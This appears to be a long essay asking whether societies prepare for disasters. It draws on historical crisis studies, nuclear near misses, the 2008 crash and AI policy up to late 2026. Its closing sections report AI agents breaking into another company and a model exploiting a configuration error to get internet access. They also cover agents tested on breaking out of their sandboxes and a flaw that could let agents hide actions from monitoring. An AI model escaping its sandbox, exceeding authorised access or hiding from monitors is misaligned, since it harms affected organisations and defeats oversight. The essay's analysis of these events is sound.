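Historians can reduce the bias by collecting cases more systematically and including some that ended quietly. Daniel Hoyer, Peter Turchin and their colleagues have tried to do this for societies in turmoil. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder et al., 2025) presents a database of 168 crises from around the world. The team built it because earlier research had concentrated on a few famous cases, such as the fall of Rome.

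*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the research. The team defined a crisis as a period when unrest, failing institutions or political instability seemed to be increasing compared with roughly the previous fifty years. They searched the literature and asked historians to suggest potential crises as well as actual ones. They found 250, from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century, and knew enough about 168 to use them.

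The crises lasted from less than a year to more than two centuries, with a median of 22 years. About half led to some kind of civil war and about 5% to some kind of collapse. The researchers measured the severity of each crisis by counting how many of 15 bad outcomes it included. These outcomes were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, so Hoyer and his colleagues concluded that there is no typical crisis. Severe crises were about as likely in 1850 as in 1000 BCE, which suggests that societies have not steadily got better at handling them.

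A state can survive a crisis that kills a large share of its people, so a collapse rate of 5% is weaker evidence for stabilising drag than it seems. In an article for SUERF, a European forum on finance, members of the team said that the vast majority of crises had ended in massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or collapse. Milder crises were more common early in a state's life and in regions where most people followed a major world religion, but both patterns were weak.

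The results on reform are more relevant to whether disasters make societies prepare. Most crises led to no reforms, and worse crises did not lead to more of them, which suggests that people don't dependably respond to bigger shocks with bigger changes. But the researchers looked for reforms such as wider voting rights and public services, which are not the same as preparation for the next danger. Reforms followed in 65% of the cases with a revolution and 23% of those without one, but this difference is hard to interpret because a revolutionary government's own new laws may count as the reform.

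The sample probably contains too few successes. As FJehn points out, people are less likely to have recorded a crisis in which almost nothing happened. A king who cut taxes after a bad harvest, and so prevented a revolt, may not appear in any chronicle. The sample may also contain too few total failures, since some societies left no records of their end. Nearly all of these crises were struggles within a state or between neighbouring states, so they provide little evidence about a danger that threatens everyone at once.

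### Four societies that escaped lightly

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four of the milder crises, in the early Roman Republic, early nineteenth-century England, Russia under Tsar Alexander II, and the United States in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It starts from a theory that unrest grows when ordinary people get poorer, too many ambitious people compete for too few high positions, and the state runs short of money. All four societies were under pressure of this sort and had violent protests, but none of these crises became a major civil war or revolution.

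In 494 BCE, many of Rome's plebs, the citizens outside its ruling patrician families, occupied a hill near the city to protest against their debts and military service. Over the next two centuries, the rulers responded to nearly every period of unrest with a concession, such as cancelling debts, redistributing land or giving the plebs officials of their own. This looks like negative feedback, in which growing anger prompted reforms that reduced it. But Rome was also at war in almost every decade, so the patricians needed the plebs as soldiers and could offer them land conquered from neighbours.

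Rome's reforms did not last. By the late second century BCE, land, debt and military service were causing trouble again, expansion had slowed, and the elite was more divided. In 133 BCE, a group of senators murdered Tiberius Gracchus, an official who wanted to redistribute land, and more than a century of intermittent violence followed.

In the United States, Theodore Roosevelt's government mediated a coal strike in 1902, and the banker J. P. Morgan encouraged a compromise. John D. Rockefeller Jr, a part-owner of mines in Colorado, began to support limited collective bargaining after a bloody conflict there in 1913 and 1914. America's entry into the First World War in 1917 diverted attention from the unrest. But workers' relative wages had started to rise before then, so the war can't be the whole explanation.

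Hoyer and colleagues offer two readings of the four cases. In the hopeful reading, enough powerful people saw trouble coming and gave up some of their wealth to prevent it. In the gloomy reading, these societies escaped because conquest brought them land and resources, and foreign enemies gave their rulers a reason to keep the public on their side. The difference matters for global dangers because humanity as a whole has no neighbours to conquer and no foreign enemy to unite it.

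Four mild cases can't settle which version is right. That would require knowing how many severe crises also had reforming elites or foreign enemies. The researchers suggest that elites usually resisted reform in severe crises, but they don't examine those crises in detail. They also accept that their four societies may have been under less pressure. The cases show that rulers sometimes make substantial concessions before they lose control, though usually after protests have begun.

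### Acting without practice

Roman leaders had several revolts to learn from, but a society that faces a new kind of disaster may get no practice. The research group AI Impacts searched for people who had nevertheless prepared for a severe and novel danger at least ten years ahead, and described the results in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020).

One researcher spent about half an hour on each of twenty leads and scored it out of ten. The most important criteria were how far ahead people had acted and how little feedback they could get on whether their solution would work. For comparison, he scored Leó Szilárd, a physicist who in the 1930s tried to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret from Germany, at 7.24. None of the new cases scored higher, and the average was 5.6. AI Impacts found no clear example of what it was looking for, although it thought six cases deserved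 more study.

The highest of the new scores, 7.11, went to early action on antibiotic resistance. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming warned that people who took too little penicillin could make microbes resistant to it. Doctors had already found penicillin-resistant staphylococci in patients by then, so Fleming was warning about a problem that had started. AI Impacts mistakenly dates the first documented cases to more than twenty years after the lecture. The Moscow–Washington hotline scored only 3.9 because the two governments set it up in response to a danger that had already appeared.

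Even people who seemed to get no feedback on their work usually had something to learn from. Switzerland could learn from other countries' wars as it planned its mountain fortifications, and officials preparing for a hurricane like Katrina could study earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case those trying to make AI safe may get some too, or that AI may be an unusual exception. People may also rarely start work on problems that give them no feedback, which would explain why the survey found few examples.

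The survey can't show how often early preparation succeeds, because its scores measure how early and how blindly people acted, not whether their efforts worked. The leads came from internet searches, friends and colleagues, and a bounty for good suggestions, so forgotten efforts were unlikely to be included. The scores are also rough, and more than half the cases could plausibly have scored higher than Szilárd's. Still, the survey somewhat supports Martin's view that societies are better at reacting than at planning, since a search for impressive planning found so little.

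### Nuclear near misses

According to *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that something like the MNM effect explains why humanity has avoided the worst disasters so far. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is an obvious test case. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris (2018) that seventy years of nuclear peace could mean that leaders and safeguards are very reliable, or that we have been extraordinarily lucky.

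Seth Baum and Robert de Neufville studied 60 incidents that might have escalated to nuclear war, and discussed the study in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. If each incident had a 1% chance of escalating, the chance that none would was about 55%, and if each had a 5% chance, it was under 5%. If just ten of them had a 25% chance each, the odds against avoiding war were about 17 to one. It is more likely that the incidents were less dangerous on average than they look, although a few may have come very close to nuclear war.

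Two incidents give an idea of what stopped the others. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder that may have been a bear and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The planes were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights to stop them. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm.

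The political scientist Scott Sagan used incidents like these in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to argue that the good safety record of American nuclear weapons owed a lot to luck. The Duluth alarm was a safety measure, but it created a danger nobody had planned for. Sagan also found that the military was slow to learn from its mistakes, partly because units had reasons to play them down or keep them secret. Turner and Vaughan found something similar in other organisations.

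The near misses are mixed evidence for stabilising drag. In both false alarms, a few people realised what was wrong and acted within minutes. In 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev also pulled back deliberately. Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. But if the bear had appeared a little later, or the officer's car had failed to start, the same people might have reacted too late. Stopping the alarms also did not remove what had caused them.

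The timing of the near misses is mildly reassuring. If incidents in the tensest years had usually led to wars that killed everyone, anyone alive to study the record would be in a world that happened to have few incidents in those years. Our records show many near misses in tense periods such as 1962 and the years around 1980, which suggests that most incidents were not so deadly. The argument is weak, however, because survivors would find about 20 incidents from a tense period whether such periods normally produced 20 harmless incidents or 40 that each had an even chance of killing everyone.

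Researchers also disagree about how much our own survival proves. Suppose someone initially thinks the chance of extinction over seventy years is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Under ordinary reasoning, seventy safe years raise the probability of the lower figure to about two thirds, since survival was nearly twice as likely if it was true. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else, will leave it at one half. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas challenges some of the striking conclusions others have drawn from this kind of selection effect. The effect is probably limited for nuclear war. Most nuclear wars would leave plenty of survivors who would know that one had happened, so the fact that nobody remembers one is evidence that the risk has not been extremely high.

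The evidence therefore counts against a very high yearly risk of nuclear war, but it does not show that societies can reliably prevent one. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of going seventy years without a nuclear war would be about half, and a war in the following seventy years would still be more likely than not.

### The financial crisis of 2008

Economists know much more about the 2008 crash, and they can compare it with an earlier crisis in which governments reacted badly. Before the 2008 crash, banks borrowed heavily to invest in risky mortgages, and regulators did little to stop them. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner writes in Boston Review that the International Monetary Fund, which is supposed to look out for such dangers, had promoted the policies that led to the crisis, as had Alan Greenspan, who ran the American central bank until 2006.

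Governments reacted forcefully after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The American central bank, the Federal Reserve, lent enormous sums to foreign central banks, Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and most large economies spent more or cut taxes. Few countries raised trade barriers the way many had in the 1930s. The recession that followed was severe, but less so than the Great Depression.

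Daniel Drezner notes in *The system worked* (2014) that many scholars of international relations had expected the system for managing the world economy to fail. He admits that he was among the pessimists during the crisis, which looks like an example of sleepwalk bias, but he now thinks the system worked. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes in *The System Worked* (2014), he says the initial shocks were more severe than in 1929, but that global economic governance responded "in a nimble and robust fashion."

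This comparison makes 2008 a better example of an averted disaster than most, because the earlier crisis gives some idea of what might have happened if governments had done nothing or made things worse. But it is only one comparison, and the world had changed in other ways. Kirshner points out that relations between the great powers were far calmer in 2008 than in 1931, when a financial crisis spiralled out of control.

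Kirshner accepts that governments prevented a collapse but gives international institutions little credit. He thinks the United States alone improvised the most important measures, the Federal Reserve's loans and the bank rescue. The promises governments made at summits were easy to keep because they mostly matched what each wanted to do anyway. Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, likewise thinks international institutions could not cope adequately. The reaction was strong, whoever deserves the credit, but if it came from improvisation, the next reaction will depend more on who is in charge at the time.

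Memory of the Depression seems to have helped in 2008. Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve at the time, had made his name as an economist by studying the Fed's mistakes in the Depression. People had learned from a disaster almost eighty years earlier how to deal with a crash after it started, but this did not stop them from letting one develop.

Drezner and his critics disagree most about what came afterwards. He considers Basel III, a set of international rules on how much of their own money banks must use, a significant reform that the banks could not prevent. Kirshner quotes the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, who thought it was "hardly any change", and mentions a January 2014 report that lobbying had weakened the rules further. The political scientist Eric Helleiner thought another global financial crisis was virtually certain if the existing system survived.

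Later events have not settled the argument. The largest banks had much more capital in 2020 than in 2007, and none of them failed during the pandemic, although the Federal Reserve again had to step in to keep markets working. In 2023 the American government protected all deposits at two failed banks, and the Swiss authorities arranged a rescue of Credit Suisse. Eighteen years have passed without another crisis on the scale of 2008, but that is a short time for such a rare event. The chance of going that long without one would be about 80% if such crises came every 80 years on average, and still about 54% if they came every 30 years.

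Politicians may also have been reluctant to put effort into preventing disasters because a prevented disaster leaves no trace. According to Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, Timothy Geithner, the incoming US Treasury secretary, told Barack Obama in January 2009 that Obama's great accomplishment would be preventing a second Great Depression. Obama said this was not enough for him, and that he was "not going to be defined by" what he had prevented.

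Kirshner describes a more troubling pattern, in which governments reacted badly to the crisis of the 1930s but then redesigned the financial system to make it safer, while after 2008 they reacted well but left most of the system in place. He thinks people became complacent again partly because the rescue had spared them a complete collapse. Two crises are too few to establish a rule, but if he is right, a strong reaction can reduce the pressure to prepare for the next crisis, and a society that repeatedly rescues itself may remain vulnerable.

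## The response to AI as a test under way

Unlike the crises of 1914, 1962 and 2008, the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is still under way, and nobody knows how it will end. Some people who disagree about society's response to it have published forecasts with numbers and dates that others can check as events unfold.

Martin, Krakovna and Schubert have all applied their ideas about disasters to AI. They worry most that companies will build systems far more capable than people and then lose control of them. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, so a weak response is harder to judge than it was for COVID-19 or the ozone layer. It could mean that society is sleepwalking or that the danger is small.

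### Restrictions at the last moment

In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, Martin imagines powerful AI arriving over a couple of years. Some warning sign gets slightly worse every day. Safety researchers raise the alarm, but most people ignore them. People learn little from smaller disasters, just as most countries learned little from SARS. Governments and newspapers announce there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments ban or restrict AI development either just before the crisis arrives or just after it is too late.

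Martin concludes from this that even a little notice could be much better than none, because a society that has wasted every earlier warning might still act on the last one.

A commenter objected that late restrictions would not work for long. Developers improve AI by using more computing power and by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. Governments can limit computing power because it depends on large numbers of expensive chips, but stopping people from finding better algorithms is much harder. The commenter expected that by the time people panicked, developers would need only ten or a hundred times more computing power to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

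Suppose a government freezes computing power at that point, and better algorithms make each chip ten times as useful every two years. The freeze then gains two years if developers had a tenth of the computing power they needed, and four years if they had a hundredth. This fits the commenter's guess that such policies would last several years at most. The commenter also feared that very persuasive AI systems would weaken any law against them.

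A few years' delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to make the technology safer, and a government could lower its limit as algorithms improved. But a restriction that starts to weaken on the first day helps only people who have a plan for the extra time, and Martin himself says that the MNM effect doesn't lead to planning.

### The case against an inattentive humanity

In 2022, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn published a story about the next few decades. In it, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, another AI tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets such incidents as quickly as it forgets oil spills. Schubert found it implausible that the public would forget so quickly. He replied that people understand oil spills, and one spill doesn't make them expect many more, whereas the harm in the story would come from a new and poorly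 understood technology that was becoming more powerful every year.

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, thought events in 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. He called the premise of such stories "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and argued that it was false. Hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Others had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Congress had held hearings, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and President Biden had issued an executive order. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy.

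Barnett also argued, based on the timing of these events, that impressive new chatbots were the main cause, more than any campaign by people who already worried about AI. If he is right, the public and governments were responding to the technology itself, as believers in stabilising drag would expect.

He predicted that governments would make their rules stricter and broader as AI became more capable and people grew more afraid of losing control of it. His reasons were that people often think ahead and listen to experts, that AI would improve noticeably over several years, which would give everyone time to study its failures, and that people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

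Barnett turned this into a testable forecast. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a realistic simulation, for example, or use a second model as a lie detector.

Barnett did not claim that such rules would be enough. He thought advanced AI might be too difficult to control with any normal amount of regulation, though he saw no strong evidence for this. He worried more about clumsy laws than about missing ones, and cited a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from breaking digital locks even when the copying itself was legal. Oliver Habryka, who had expected people to learn the wrong lesson from an AI accident, told Barnett that he still didn't expect regulators to require tests that a deceptive AI could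 not fool. Both men expected regulation, but they disagreed about whether it would deal with the hardest part of the problem.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares later ran, had argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for AI as capable as people, meaning no event after which everyone would know that it was time to act and that nobody would look foolish for doing so. Leading researchers had said publicly that they would believe such AI was close when they could see how to build it with the tools they had, or when their own work stopped feeling difficult. Yudkowsky thought such signs would appear only when the AI was almost finished.

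Barnett replied that this was part of an outdated picture of the future. Yudkowsky had once imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that improved itself within weeks or hours, before the rest of the world noticed. Instead, large companies have sold increasingly capable systems to the public for years.

This answers only part of Yudkowsky's argument. People can watch a danger grow for years and still disagree about when to act, as the engineers who worked on Challenger's O-rings did. The events of 2023 made it respectable to worry about AI, which is part of what a fire alarm does, but they did not produce agreement that it was time to act.

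Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that even a dramatic incident may fail to produce that agreement, because people have to infer that it is a warning shot. In early 2023, a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney threatened some of its users. A few people saw this as an alarming sign of how AI might behave once it could carry out its threats, but most saw it as a funny bug, which Microsoft patched.

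Gwern thinks this is what normally happens after near misses. By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, and an AI that tries something beyond its abilities usually looks ridiculous. People can say "that was close" or "nothing happened, so the danger was exaggerated", and those who profit from carrying on will prefer the second explanation. After enough incidents, nobody is surprised any more. Vaughan described the same process at NASA.

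People sometimes treat an incident as a warning, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did after the Cuban missile crisis, though Gwern is right that nothing forces them to. People can also decide beforehand what would change their minds, which makes an incident harder to explain away. A group of forecasters did this for AI in the spring of 2023.

### What forecasters thought a disaster would prove

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and tried to find questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. At the start, the typical worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

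Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a powerful OpenAI model. Barnett had reacted to the same events in the same way.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists society's response as one of four main sources of disagreement between sceptics and participants worried about AI. The sceptics tended to believe that dangers would become obvious before they were critical and that people would then deal with them. The typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. If good safeguards take twenty years to build, society would barely finish by 2045 but would have centuries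 to spare before 2450.

The researchers asked about "escalating warning shots", meaning two separate events before 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The table gives each group's typical answers after about an hour's work on the question.

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens by 2030 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 17% | 1.3% |
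| Risk if it does not happen | 23% | 0.1% |

Such disasters would make the sceptics about thirteen times as worried, because they would learn that AI was more dangerous than they had thought and that people had failed to control it. The worried group would become somewhat less worried. They already believed AI was dangerous, and presumably expected the deaths to provoke a useful response.

But when they spent only about ten minutes on a version of the question, their typical estimate after such disasters was 37%, higher than before. Eleven people are too few for much precision, but the reversal suggests that even specialists who had thought about AI risk for years had no settled view on whether a disaster would make people safer. Both groups also considered the disasters unlikely, so learning whether they had happened was not expected to bring a typical pair of opponents noticeably closer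 together.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the worried participants expected people to pay attention to the risk. They typically gave an 80% chance that the American government would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, while the sceptics gave only 10%. Such a requirement would not have changed the typical risk estimate in either group. An enforced international pause of at least six months would have reduced the worried group's estimate to 9%, but they saw only a 5% chance of such a pause.

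The participants who feared AI most expected regulation but thought it would hardly help. Barnett's evidence that governments were paying attention was a good reply to stories in which nobody reacts, but it was not enough to answer these participants' doubts about regulation.

### What became of the promises of 2023

Biden's executive order was Barnett's first example of society waking up. It required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Three days later he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

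Barnett's other examples had mixed results. No leading company paused its training because of the 2023 open letter. Governments held further summits, but by the Paris summit in February 2025 they were talking more about investment than danger, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Britain did keep the research institute it had founded to test advanced models.

Some legislatures passed binding rules. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024, then a year later signed a milder one that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge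 state AI laws that conflicted with his policy.

AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, while federal policy became looser. This is the opposite of what Barnett predicted, at least for those years. His forecast about deception still has eight years to run, and he never said progress would be smooth. But he treated an executive order as a sign of how society would behave, when it was one president's decision, which the next could cancel. The 80% chance the worried forecasters gave to mandatory testing by 2030 also looks high now.

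### What happened in 2026

The federal government began to return to the subject in June 2026. Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining advanced models before release, apparently because the models posed risks to computer security, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

In July, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in September in *Path to Astra*.

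On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advanced, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of its rival OpenAI, promised to match it. The other two remained appeals because they required other companies and governments to act.

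Eight days later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported.

Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. OpenAI had cut off internet access and directed teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

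On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board members review the results. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

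The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, was investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Lawyers expected it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, whose tasks include considering how existing liability laws apply to AI.

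Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date.

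The steps taken in 2026 varied greatly in how binding they were. Amodei's appeal for global cooperation and Trump's praise for self-policing were only statements. OpenAI's pauses were actions, but the company could end them whenever it chose. The accord was a set of promises to act. Of the American steps described here, only the trade commission's investigation relied on legal force, and it applied existing laws.

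### How little it took, and how long

The Hugging Face breach killed no one and was far milder than the disasters in the forecasters' question, yet within weeks it had contributed to a pause in training and a federal accord. Voluntary action, then, did not require a disaster. Binding federal rules evidently take more to trigger, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows how much more.

The breach had some advantages as a warning. It was sudden, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible, so nobody could blame another cause. People still drew different conclusions from the year's events, as Gwern would expect. Amodei concluded that the industry should control its pace. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the trade commission, warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that kept out competitors. Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial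 intelligence", to capture what the White House called the technology's promise.

The delay was short by government standards. The table starts from the end of the breach on 13 July and uses the overshoot rule. The two doubling times are only illustrations, because nobody can measure the danger from AI the way health officials count deaths.

| Step | Time after the breach | Growth if the danger doubles every year | Growth if it doubles every four months |
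|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its first pause | 5 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Companies sign the accord | 11 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Deadline for external auditors | 24 weeks | 1.4 times | 2.6 times |
| Deadline for minimum internal controls | 29 weeks | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |

These delays are tolerable unless the danger is already close to a catastrophic level. Waiting for legislation could be much worse. Barnett's forecast would still come true if Congress acted at the end of 2034, but a danger that doubled every year from July 2026 would be about 350 times as large by then.

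Counting from July 2026 also makes the response look faster than it was. Scientists and executives had compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war more than three years earlier, and many of the measures in the accord were already familiar by then. One commenter on Martin's post described a theory that leaders in a crisis adopt whatever policies are already circulating in prestigious places. Audits and outside evaluations fit that description well, which suggests that the years people spent proposing them helped.

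### Whether it was strong enough to last

Soares had inferred from COVID-19 that a warning shot would change little, but in 2026 OpenAI reacted much as Hubinger and Shah had hoped a developer would. It interrupted valuable work, tested its defences and withheld a product. Even if politicians learn nothing from small accidents, these can also help by giving engineers a real failure to study, as air crashes do.

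Much of this was also in OpenAI's own interest. A company whose agents break into other firms may face lawsuits and lose customers, and few businesses want to buy a model that goes beyond its instructions. The reaction therefore resembles people staying at home in 2020 to protect themselves, and is weak evidence of what a company would do if a model were obedient, profitable and dangerous only to the rest of the world.

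Self-interest also limits how long one company can pause. If OpenAI stops for a year, its rivals can overtake it and still benefit from any safety the pause adds. This free-riding explains why two of Amodei's three proposals required agreement with others. The accord does not address the problem, because companies that improve their monitoring can all continue at full speed.

Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, which study the dangers of AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported in October that OpenAI had told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness affecting safeguards in use, but that they had not verified this.

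This finding bears on Habryka's doubt. Monitoring is useful against a deceptive AI only if the AI can't switch it off or hide from it, and auditors who only confirm that a company has a monitoring system wouldn't discover whether the AI can do either. Baker Botts notes that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the accord's controls are, and that the controls do not seem to cover the wider industry.

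The pauses were short, but that doesn't prove the alarm faded. OpenAI says it resumed training after strengthening its defences, much as NASA resumed flights after repairing the cracked fuel duct. But more than 100 organisations had to be told about unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents. If each incident leads to a repair and a restart, people may get used to them, as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings.

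### The best reading from each side

Someone who believes in stabilising drag can point to how much companies and the government did before anyone died. The company most directly involved stopped training twice within about two months, despite strong commercial reasons to continue. Rival executives publicly agreed that the industry should control its pace. A president who had cancelled his predecessor's safety order was backing outside audits twenty months later, and in December his officials were still meeting the companies to set deadlines. Hobbhahn's story, in which people forget each incident within days, was wrong about 2026. If incidents this small provoke a response, worse ones should provoke a stronger one, probably including new laws.

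All these facts are also consistent with sleepwalking. On this reading, the companies and the government took only the steps that let them carry on. OpenAI restarted its training within days, without waiting for outsiders to verify its repairs. Companies racing one another promised to supervise themselves, and the only person who could have ordered them all to slow down in the United States had refused. The biggest change in federal policy since 2023 had been the removal of a binding requirement. If the danger is as great as Amodei and others say, a one-page agreement that nobody can enforce is a very small response.

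Martin's view fits the events about as well as either of the other two. The reactions were quicker than many pessimists would have predicted, and each followed an incident. Few of the measures were in place beforehand, although people had proposed them for years. The sudden change of attitude in Martin's scenario, in which governments ban or restrict AI development, had not happened by December 2026.

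These readings will be a little easier to tell apart once the companies' deadlines pass. If the companies hire auditors by the end of December, they will have kept one promise. It would be stronger evidence of drag if a company delayed a profitable model because those auditors found something serious, at a time when no recent break-in had frightened anyone.
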